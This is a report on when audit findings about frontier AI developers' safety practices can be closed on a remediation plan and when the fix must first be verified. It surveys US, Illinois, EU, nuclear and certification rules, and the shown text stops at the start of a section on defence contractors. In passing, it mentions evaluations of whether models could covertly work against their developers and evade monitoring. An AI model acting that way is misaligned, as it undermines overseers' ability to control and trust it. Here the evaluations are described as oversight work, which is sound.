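# Closing AI safety audit findings when remediation is scheduled but not verified

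## What an audit finding is and what it means to close one

In an audit, an auditor systematically gathers evidence about what an organisation does and compares it with what a law, a standard or the organisation's own policy requires. If the two differ, the auditor records the gap as an audit finding. The organisation then has to remove the gap and its cause, which auditors call remediation. The finding is closed when someone decides that it needs no further follow-up.

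Remediation can take months, so organisations often answer a finding with a remediation schedule, a written plan with steps, owners and dates. Whoever is in charge of the finding can close it because the schedule looks good (closure on plan), or wait until someone other than the people who made the fix has checked that it exists and works (verified closure). An intermediate status, conditional closure, lapses unless somebody verifies the work by a set date. US federal agencies have had written rules about following up on promised fixes since at least 1982. The question is much newer for companies that build AI, because audits of their safety practices are only getting started.

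This report concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as work in which independent outsiders rigorously check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and assess its systems and practices against the relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information, such as internal risk assessments, decision logs and interviews with staff. Developers have mostly arranged outside assessments by private contract, although Illinois now has an audit law.

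Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. In January 2026 they put the best current practice at level 1 and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. This affects closure as much as the original finding, because auditors need access inside the company to inspect a fix.

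### The parts of a finding

A hypothetical developer's safety policy forbids giving staff access to a new model until a review committee has signed off on it. In May, an outside auditor finds in the access logs that the company gave about 400 of its engineers access to a new model on 3 March. The model does not appear in the committee's minutes.

That observation is not yet a finding. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes the standards that government auditors follow, known as GAGAS. *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* lists four elements of a finding: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Auditors develop these elements as far as the audit's objectives require, and usually add a recommendation. GAO wrote this version for financial audits, but the four elements also fit a skipped safety review fairly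 well.

| Part | What it records | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The required or expected state | Company policy: no staff access before the committee signs off |
| Condition | What the auditor found | About 400 engineers got access to a model that the committee had never reviewed |
| Cause | Why the condition differs from the criterion | The release tool does not ask for a sign-off, so the release manager has to remember it |
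| Effect | The actual or possible consequence | Engineers worked with a model whose dangers the committee had not assessed |
| Recommendation | What the auditor proposes | Make the release tool refuse access until it holds a recorded sign-off |

The effect could be serious even though nothing reached the public. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, count misuse by insiders, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the risks a model can pose before public release. They also give a deployment decision made without the required safety sign-off as an example of an event that could justify an unscheduled audit.

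The cause is the most important part of a finding to get right for closure. If the auditor had recorded only the condition, the developer could have reviewed the March model late and truthfully reported that the gap was gone, and the next release could still have skipped the committee in the same way. Naming the wrong cause is nearly as bad. If the release manager knew the rule and ignored it to meet a deadline, a reminder in the release tool would change very little. Under GAO's guidance, auditors can test a stated cause by asking whether the evidence makes a convincing case that it is the key factor.

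### From draft to closure

In June the auditor sends the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a defined opportunity to correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, with enough controls to prevent them from steering the conclusions. They also want the company's objections recorded. In this case, the developer points out that two committee members had seen test results for the model in February. The auditor adds this to the report but keeps the finding, because the policy requires the committee to make a decision and it never did. The auditor issues the final report on 1 July.

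On 15 July the developer agrees with the finding and sends a schedule. The committee will review the March model by the end of July. The head of deployment will change the release tool by 30 September so that it blocks access without a sign-off. Until then, the head of safety will approve each internal release by hand. This is an interim safeguard, a temporary measure that limits harm while the gap remains. The auditor thinks the schedule addresses the cause and accepts it on 22 July.

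On 30 September the developer reports that the work is done. In November the auditor tries to release a dummy model without a sign-off and compares every internal release since the change with the committee's minutes. The release tool blocks the dummy model, but the comparison shows that one model reached staff through an older research cluster, which the tool does not control. The developer extends the tool to that cluster in December. In January the auditor repeats both checks, finds no exceptions and closes the finding.

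Gomez and colleagues give a similar sample finding. In it, a developer's incident logs keep too little of the conversation for anyone to investigate an incident properly, because routine deletion removes the data first. The entry has a medium risk rating, an impact, a recommendation to keep flagged sessions for longer, and a management response with an owner and a due date in the first quarter. The response is "subject to legal review", which could delay or shrink the fix. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors will need evidence to confirm closure.

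### Resolved and closed

Four events in the invented case are easy to confuse: the developer agreed to the finding (15 July), the auditor accepted the plan (22 July), the developer reported the fix done (30 September), and the auditor verified it (January). At the end of July, the auditor knew only what the developer intended to do and how good its written plan was. The September report added the developer's sincere but mistaken belief that the work was complete. Closing the finding on that basis would have left the research cluster open.

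US federal practice distinguishes agreeing on a fix from carrying it out. The main text is the Office of Management and Budget's *Transmittal of Revised OMB Circular A-50, Audit, Inspection, or Evaluation Follow-Up* (2024), which binds federal agencies but not AI companies. For most audits, it defines "resolution" as the point at which the auditors and the agency's management agree on corrective action, and "corrective action" as the measures that carry out the agreement. A "resolved" recommendation is therefore one with an agreed plan, though most people would take the word to mean that the problem had been fixed.

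A recommendation can count as resolved without a plan for corrective action. If management disagrees with the auditors, the recommendation is resolved once management makes its final decision, which can be that no corrective action is necessary. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is risk acceptance, a recorded decision by a named person to leave a gap unfixed.

Agencies generally have at most 180 days to reach resolution, meaning agreement. The circular sets no fixed deadline for corrective action, but says it should be timely and consistent with management's decision. A senior official in each agency should also coordinate with the inspector general, "as appropriate", to confirm whether the agency has completed the action it reported.

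Circular A-50 does not define closure, so inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, use their own definitions. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General (OIG) counts a recommendation as closed when the OIG itself has determined that the agency has done enough to implement it fully. Until then, the recommendation stays open even if it is "resolved", and the OIG can change it back to "unresolved" if progress is too slow.

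One audit concerning AI shows how a recommendation can be "resolved" without being closed. In December 2024 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (OIG) reported on how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI for intelligence work, and made five recommendations. Each agency agreed with the recommendations addressed to it, and the OIG marked all five "resolved" in the same report. Two of them told the agencies to send Congress reports that had been due in June 2023. For another, the FBI had promised an assessment of its AI needs "as soon as practicable" but gave no date. The OIG wrote that it would close each recommendation once it received documentation that the agency had completed the action. On 31 March 2025 it still listed four of the five as open.

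This audit covered two agencies' plans and paperwork, so it applies only in part to a frontier developer. Documents were reasonable evidence there because the auditors had mostly asked for documents. They would be much weaker evidence in the case of the skipped safety review. A genuine screenshot of the new rule in the release tool would not have revealed the research cluster.

Circular A-50 has long failed to tell agencies when to close an audit recommendation. One aim of the 1982 version, the Office of Management and Budget's *Audit Followup*, was to make sure that agencies take the corrective action they promise. Ten years later, GAO reviewed four agencies (Education, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs and NASA) and found that managers did not always make sure an action was complete before claiming credit for it, or keep adequate records to support the claim. GAO attributed this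 partly to the circular's lack of guidance on closure.

GAO's *Audit Resolution* (1992) proposed three permissible grounds for closing an audit recommendation: the agency has carried out the agreed action, it has done something else that essentially meets the auditors' intent, or circumstances have changed so that the recommendation no longer applies. It also called for agencies to supply documents that would let someone verify the claim. The Office of Management and Budget did not intend to make the change, and GAO then filed both of its own recommendations as "Closed – Not Implemented", so even auditors sometimes close a recommendation that has not been carried out.

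GAO's grounds are sensible and an AI auditor could use them, but the auditor would need to be careful about closing a finding because circumstances have changed. AI developers replace their models often. If the hypothetical developer had withdrawn the March model in August, someone could have argued that the finding no longer applied, even though the release tool still let unreviewed models through.

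### Who can close a finding

In the federal agencies that GAO reviewed, managers claimed that work on their own programmes was complete. The AI equivalent would be a developer's deployment team marking a finding about deployment as closed. Anyone else who closes a finding is at least somewhat removed from the fix, but also gives something up by closing it.

Internal audit is the nearest candidate. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers set up an internal audit function that checks the company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. A chief audit executive would run it with employees, an outside firm, or a mix of the two (co-sourcing). They think keeping an internal chief who can call in outside specialists gives the most flexibility. An in-house team is well placed to follow a fix over several months because it already has secure access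 and knows the people involved. Following up is also part of the job. Under the professional standard reproduced in ACCA's *A brief guide to follow up*, internal auditors must confirm that management has implemented their recommendations or its own action plans.

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. Closing a finding also takes it off the board's list of open findings, so internal audit loses a reason to keep asking a busy engineering team for evidence.

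An outside auditor is more independent than an internal one but has less leverage over the developer. Access to the developer's systems depends on an agreement with the developer, so an auditor who closes the last finding may also be giving up the last reason to go back in. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of an audit's results, but they warn that an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Such an auditor loses some goodwill by keeping a finding open for six months, but closing it too early does the auditor no harm until the gap comes back and damages both the auditor's reputation and the developer's.

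A certification body is an outside organisation that attests that a company meets a published standard. Gomez and colleagues note that frontier developers already hold security certifications of this kind. The certification body has leverage because it can withhold or suspend the certificate while a serious finding is open. Once it closes the finding and issues the certificate, it loses most of that leverage until the next scheduled visit, and customers who rely on the certificate may never learn that there was a finding.

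Regulators can be stricter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends warning letters to firms that break its rules, and may later send a close-out letter. It does so only after the firm has made the corrections and the agency has verified them, not on the firm's word that it has acted or will act. Even then, the agency commits itself to rather little. In *World Packaging Solutions, LLC* (2021), a close-out letter sent to a medical device firm three months after the warning, the FDA wrote that the firm appeared to have addressed the violations, and that future inspections would further assess whether the corrections were adequate and would last.

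The FDA can write so cautiously because it expects to inspect again. A regulator of AI developers could easily copy the wording, but it would also need the legal right to reinspect and staff who can tell whether a release control works. Without those, it would probably learn nothing more about the problem after closing the finding.

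## What AI audit laws, agreements and reviews say about fixing findings

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to publish their audit findings, but it has no specific rule requiring them to fix the problems found. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for fixes but lets each company judge when it has made one. The European Commission can accept a developer's promise and close the matter. The clearest duty to respond to an audit is in the EU's Digital Services Act, but that duty applies to an AI developer only if it runs a very large online platform or search engine.

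| Instrument | What must happen after a gap is found | By when | Who checks the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The developer publishes the audit report | 30 days after receiving it | Nobody in particular, though the next yearly audit may catch a failed fix |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company makes sure that issues "are remediated" | No date | The company's internal team and a committee of its board |
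| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission may request measures, or make the developer's commitments binding | No date in the article | No named checker, though the Commission has powers to investigate |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform adopts the auditor's recommendations or explains why not | One month for the written answer | The next yearly audit |

### The Illinois Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the Act. These are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement applies to each company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the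 company first qualifies, whichever is later.

Section 10 requires the developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and to implement and comply with it. The auditor therefore checks the company against its own framework as well as the statute. The framework must cover how the developer reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the hypothetical developer had included its review-committee rule in its framework, the auditor could report the release to 400 engineers as a deviation from the Act.

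The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also describe any material deviations, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", give any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes, and include a detailed assessment of internal controls. These requirements come close to GAO's four elements of a finding, but the word "rationale" leaves a gap because it means someone's reason for departing from the rule. In the invented case nobody had a reason, because the release tool never prompted anyone for a sign-off. A good auditor would record that cause anyway, but a report that gave only the developer's reasons could arguably satisfy the Act.

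The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The Act requires no further steps for the finding itself. The developer need not reply to the auditor, accept or reject the recommendations, set dates or report that the work is done, and no auditor or official has to check a fix. If the hypothetical developer's report were dated 1 July, the developer would have to publish it by 31 July and could sensibly include its remediation schedule. It would not have to update the page afterwards, so a customer who looked in December could still find the July schedule.

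A developer breaks the law for as long as it departs from its own framework, so it does have to remove the gap eventually. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. A published finding gives the Attorney General an obvious place to start, and a second report with the same deviation could support a claim for the higher amount. But $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, so avoiding embarrassment may be a stronger motive than avoiding the penalty.

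The next yearly audit is the closest thing to verification. It covers all of Section 10 again, so a competent auditor should notice any serious gap that remains. But the developer may have hired a different firm, and the Act does not require the new auditor to start from last year's findings. The report also has to cover only "material" deviations, so a partial fix could shrink a gap enough to keep it out of the report. In the invented case, under the Illinois timetable, nobody would have had to look for the overlooked research cluster until the following year. Even then, a new auditor could easily watch the release tool block a dummy model and check nothing else.

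An auditor who wanted to go back sooner would need the developer's agreement. The Act entitles the auditor to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit duties it sets out, and those duties end with the report. The two sides could write a return visit into their contract before the audit starts, when the developer does not yet know what the auditor will find.

The Act is stricter about claims that a fix has succeeded. A large frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, and announcing a repair that never happened would be one. The Act excepts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but this exception might not apply to the hypothetical developer's report of 30 September. The company honestly believed that its tool now covered every release, but a court might ask whether anyone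 had looked for other routes to the model before the company said so. A cautious developer therefore has some reason to get a fix checked before announcing it.

A developer can also remove a deviation by amending its framework instead of changing its practice. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The hypothetical company could rewrite its rule so that the committee reviews a model only before more than 1,000 employees get access. The next auditor would then not object to a release to 400, but the engineers would still be using a model whose dangers nobody had assessed. Sometimes an amendment is the right answer, because some rules turn out to be unworkable. Anyone deciding whether to close the finding would need to compare the old framework with the new one and read the justification sceptically.

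The Act provides more follow-up for an employee's complaint than for an auditor's finding. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on safety incidents and believe that the company is breaking the Act or creating a specific and substantial danger. The company must send the person who complained monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Officers and directors must see the complaints and responses at least quarterly, unless the complaint is about them. A covered engineer who knew that the research cluster was still open could use this channel or go to the Attorney General, and the Act forbids the developer to retaliate. The complaint could bring some attention to the failed fix months before an auditor returned.

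State officials have a small part in remediation. The developer sends them a redacted report, but they have no duty to respond to it or to keep a list of open findings. From 2029 the emergency management agency must send the legislature and the Governor a yearly report, but its required contents mainly concern critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. The Act requires those incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but sets no such deadline for a safeguard that has failed an audit and has not yet hurt anyone.

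The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if that document requires independent audits substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones and meets other conditions. Illinois has no rule about checking fixes, so a federal law could also omit one and still qualify.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

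Unlike the Illinois Act, the accord covers fixes. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passages. The internal team is to ensure that the controls work "and that any issues are remediated". The board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and is also to ensure that the company remediates the issues. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are operating as intended, but has no stated role in deciding whether a problem is fixed.

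None of the four layers defines "remediated" or sets a deadline, although the signatories write in their introduction that companies should see issues "promptly identified and resolved". In federal audit language, "resolved" would mean only that both sides had agreed on what to do. The signatories presumably meant that the problem should be gone, but the company's own people decide when it is. The hypothetical developer's internal team would have wrongly told the board on 30 September that the skipped-review problem was remediated, and nobody outside the company would have been required to check again.

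A board committee could do better than that, since it hears from the outside auditor as well as from management. It could require verified closure, counting a serious issue as remediated only after the auditor had retested the control. A company could adopt this rule now without any change to the accord.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with agreements made by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, the safeguards that CFIUS negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced. The article's author, who worked on such agreements, objects that the accord's signatories merely "believe" that companies "should" adopt the four layers. This is a little overstated, because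 the signatories also write that their companies "are committed to doing this". The contrast with CFIUS on verification is a stronger criticism. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance, so a company that left an issue open would only be breaking a promise.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may carry out the outside assessments or what makes an assessor independent, a gap that matters before any finding is made. Two developers could keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. She also argues that a well-designed remediation process can fail if the assessor softened the original finding under pressure. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but her point about findings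 seems right. If the hypothetical auditor had agreed to describe the March release as a documentation lapse, the developer could have fully corrected the documentation without changing the release tool.

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five commitments with deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

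These deadlines are for setting up the system, and none of them concerns what happens to a finding. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even the board meeting is one that each company "will aim to" hold, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The dates are awkward too, because the companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor can't make a finding without a criterion. An auditor who started in the first week of January might discover that a model had reached a system it was not supposed to access, but have no agreed standard for the control that should have stopped it. The standards are also internal, so the company writes the criteria for its own audit, as is common in auditing and partly the case under the Illinois Act. The auditor should therefore check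 whether a standard is adequate before reporting that the company meets it.

According to CNA, the roadmap concerns controls that monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and keep them from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. It could be confused with a remediation schedule, since both list work that the company has yet to do. But the roadmap comes before any audit and need not address a recorded gap or its cause. Suppose that a company's roadmap promises a new monitoring system by October 2027, and in March the auditor finds that the existing one misses most of the relevant activity. The company might reply that the roadmap already covers the problem. The auditor should still record the finding and ask how the company will limit the harm until October.

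In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, discussed having independent auditors report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. "We're not just going to sit around and wait", he said of the companies' assurances. None of the five December commitments gives the government a right to inspect, so for now verification depends on what each company arranges.

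### The European Union

The EU's AI Act starts from a regulator's investigation rather than a yearly audit. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with certain duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to take mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level.

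Before requesting any of this, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to implement mitigation measures, the Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Suppose an evaluation shows that a model helps users attack power grids, and the provider promises a better misuse filter within six months. The Commission could issue its decision the next day, almost six months before the filter is due.

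Article 93 allows closure on plan. This is better than ordinary closure on plan in one respect, because the provider would be bound by a legal decision and not just by its own schedule. But the article does not require the commitments to have completion dates, and it does not assign anyone to check that the provider has kept them. The Commission has discretion to address both gaps when it drafts a decision, by requiring a date, an interim safeguard and an outside test of the filter, and by withholding the declaration until the test is done.

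The European Commission has the power to check a fix. It can demand documents and information from providers, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The recitals of its implementing rules mention access through programming interfaces and to source code. These powers go beyond what an Illinois auditor has after delivering a report. But an official would still have to decide to reopen a matter after the Commission had publicly declared that there was nothing more to do.

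The Digital Services Act handles this last problem better. Its Article 71 also lets the Commission accept binding commitments and declare that there are no further grounds for action, but it expressly lets the Commission reopen proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially, or if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. Article 93 of the AI Act has no matching clause. The Commission could probably start a new inquiry into a broken commitment, but the provider would have more room to contest it.

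The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 yet. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq, 2026) dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

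Information requests like these come early in an investigation. According to Mondaq, if the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and then move to corrective measures. Four months would have been quick for a case to reach binding commitments. Later providers will point to the first decision under Article 93 when they negotiate their own commitments.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe for achieving compliance, which Illinois does not require.

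The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report stating the measures it will take. If it does not follow a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance. A company can seldom complete its planned fixes within a month, so the report is in effect a remediation schedule. Its advantage is that the company must respond to every recommendation, openly refusing any it disagrees with. The hypothetical developer would have had to state by 1 August what it intended to do about the release tool.

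Article 37 has no separate check on whether the platform carried out its plan. As in Illinois, the main opportunity to check is the next yearly audit, but the auditor under Article 37 is better placed because it has last year's recommendations and the platform's written answers. The Digital Services Act is stricter once the Commission has formally found that a very large platform broke its special duties. Article 75 then requires the platform to draw up an action plan that includes a commitment to an independent audit of how it carries out the other measures.

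Most of this could apply to AI fairly easily, because a platform's recommendation system and a frontier model are both complicated products that change often and that outsiders struggle to inspect. The yearly interval fits less well. A developer may have replaced the audited model before the next audit begins, and the new auditor would then need to work out whether the new model included the fix. An AI version of Article 37 would probably need an earlier check for serious findings, perhaps tied to the next major release.

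### Current practice at the developers

Developers already give outsiders access under private agreements, but these also include few arrangements for fixing findings. In a pilot review at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, the company reported fixes that the reviewers did not verify.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will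 look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

Depending on the evaluation, assessors can get versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Apollo will also see records of behaviour that OpenAI flagged and of how OpenAI intervened. Assessors with this kind of access could check a fix properly by rerunning the test that exposed the problem, reading the changed code and seeing whether the monitoring system now catches the behaviour.

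ITPro's account of the agreements includes no deadline for OpenAI to answer a finding and no commitment that an assessor will retest a fix. OpenAI plans public reports and longer "embedded engagements", so assessors may end up retesting fixes if the same people stay long enough. Agreeing on retesting in advance would be safer, because an assessor who reports a problem in the last week of an engagement has no time to check the repair, and the company would then be the only source for whether it worked.

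Goodfire's researchers will help with debugging. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own research staff, though Goodfire will also publish what it finds. If its researchers help design a fix, someone else should verify it. Desai makes the same point about firms that help design a control and later assess it. OpenAI has four assessors, so it could fairly easily have one of the others do the check.

OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which provides for an "auditor or evaluator". The four projects are mostly technical evaluations of models and safeguards. They seem less suited to detecting problems like the skipped safety review, which an auditor would discover by comparing access logs with a committee's minutes. The Illinois audit will cover that kind of compliance, so by 2028 OpenAI may need a different kind of firm, or a team skilled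 in both technical evaluation and compliance auditing. A developer can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and the certification body has its own rules for handling gaps.

Developers have also acknowledged gaps without waiting for an auditor. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, developers said they had only partly implemented their own safety frameworks. Today that mostly affects their reputation. Once the Illinois duty to implement the framework takes effect in 2028, an unfinished part of it could be a violation, and the first auditors may well find a list of known gaps that already have scheduled completion dates. Developers will want auditors to accept those dates as an answer, but the Act would still have the auditor report any material deviation that existed at the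 time of the audit, even if a fix was scheduled.

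## Deciding whether a plan is enough to close a finding

Developers who want an auditor to accept a scheduled fix in place of a finished one can cite precedents in nuclear safety and certification. The FDA's rule for closing warning letters is much stricter. Most existing rules depend on how serious the gap is and how soon someone will check it again.

### Nuclear safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most permissive rule. If a government asks, it sends foreign experts to review the country's nuclear regulator, and some years later a second team checks what the country has done about their recommendations. The second team can close a recommendation "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion in due time".

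The team that visited Madrid in early 2025 used this category often. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to Spain* (2025), the team closed all 32 of the 2018 recommendations and suggestions it reviewed. The first four chapters cover twelve of these, and the team closed six of the twelve on confidence that the work would be finished. One of the six had called for a schedule of how long to keep each type of record. The regulator had since updated its general records procedure, but its retention schedule dated from October 2018, the month of the original review, and only the archive staff knew about it. A working group was going to review the schedule.

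Another recommendation was that Spain require nuclear operators to inform the public about radiation risks. Spain had issued decrees on this, but nobody had written the detailed guidance on what operators must tell people. The team closed the recommendation and made a new suggestion that the regulator consider writing the guidance. That is defensible, because the new suggestion covers only what was still missing. But a suggestion is weaker than a recommendation, and someone who counted only the 2018 items would think Spain had finished the work.

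Teams sometimes leave items open. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) records 29 of 43 items as closed, and the *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report* from the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, records 12 of 20. The IAEA warns against comparing such numbers between countries.

The IAEA's leniency is partly justified because its findings concern a regulator's laws, staffing and procedures. Changing a law can take years, the team stays for about a week, and a gap such as an archive without a schedule doesn't quickly make a reactor dangerous. The same approach might suit a finding that an AI developer's safety framework doesn't specify who approves amendments, but it would be a poor way to handle a safeguard that doesn't work.

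The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the plants themselves and is lenient only about small violations. Under its *Enforcement Policy*, the NRC normally treats a violation of very low significance as "noncited". The inspector records the violation, but the operator gets no formal notice and does not have to reply. The operator must enter the violation in its corrective action programme, the plant's system for tracking problems until they are fixed. It must also return to compliance within a reasonable time or show "objective evidence of plans" to do so. Wilful violations do not normally qualify. The NRC revised the policy in February 2026, but its list of changes does not include these criteria (NRC, 2026).

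The policy calls this "disposition", though people sometimes describe it as closing the violation. The NRC has decided what to do about enforcement, but the operator still has to fix the problem. The NRC may know very little about the fix at that point. According to its *Enforcement Manual*, the inspection report describes the corrective action taken or planned "if known".

The NRC can do this because it relies on a programme that has already passed an inspection. An operator without an approved programme gets the same treatment only if it found the violation itself and, by the end of the inspection, has corrected it or committed to specific corrective action. The NRC also sends a team to each plant from time to time to check that the programme gets problems fixed.

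In 2026 the NRC decided to reduce those checks by sending the team every three years and cutting it from four people to two, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary. Together with other changes, this reduces routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justifies the cut in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) by citing the industry's improved performance, better technology and instructions from Congress and the president. Whether or not the cut is right for reactors, a small violation may now wait longer before an outsider looks at the fix.

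No regulator has inspected and approved an AI developer's corrective action programme. An AI auditor who wanted to copy the NRC should therefore start from the stricter rule that the NRC applies to operators without an approved programme. In the invented case of the skipped safety review, the developer would not have qualified under that rule, because the auditor found the problem.

### Certification

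AI developers are most likely to encounter the rule in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, including those that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, which decides whether certifiers are competent, assesses them against both standards at once, as its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) shows.

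The standard calls a gap a nonconformity. According to the clause reproduced by European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, the certifier must have verified the correction and corrective action for every major nonconformity before granting a certificate. For a minor one, it only has to review and accept the client's plan. A correction repairs the instance, as the hypothetical developer would do by reviewing the March model late. A corrective action removes the cause, which here would mean changing the release tool.

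A nonconformity is minor if it "does not affect the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results". A developer could argue that the March release was minor because only one model had skipped the committee. The auditor could answer that the release tool would let any model skip the committee, so the system can't ensure that reviews happen. The auditor has the better argument, but a certifier who wanted to keep the client might accept the developer's, and could then issue the certificate without testing the tool.

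A company can get a certificate on the strength of a plan while the finding remains open. Schellman, Desai's certification firm, tells clients that a nonconformity stays open without evidence of remediation, even if they have sent an acceptable plan and evidence of correction. Brand Compliance, a Dutch certifier, has its auditors verify that the measures for a minor nonconformity worked "at the latest during the next audit", which is usually about a year away.

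It is less clear whether a certifier may accept a plan in product certification, which falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. European Accreditation describes a scheme whose owner allowed this for minor gaps in the management system behind the product. It also gives the opposing view, that a product either conforms or does not, so the client must resolve every nonconformity before the certification decision. This could matter if anyone starts certifying individual AI models. Certifying that a model is safe to deploy would be a much stronger claim than certifying that its developer has a decent management system, and a plan to make the model safe later would hardly support the stronger claim.

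### Defence contractors

The best example of conditional closure is the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which tests whether contractors protect sensitive government information. Level 2 has 110 requirements, each worth one, three or five points depending on its importance. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses the value of each requirement it fails to meet.

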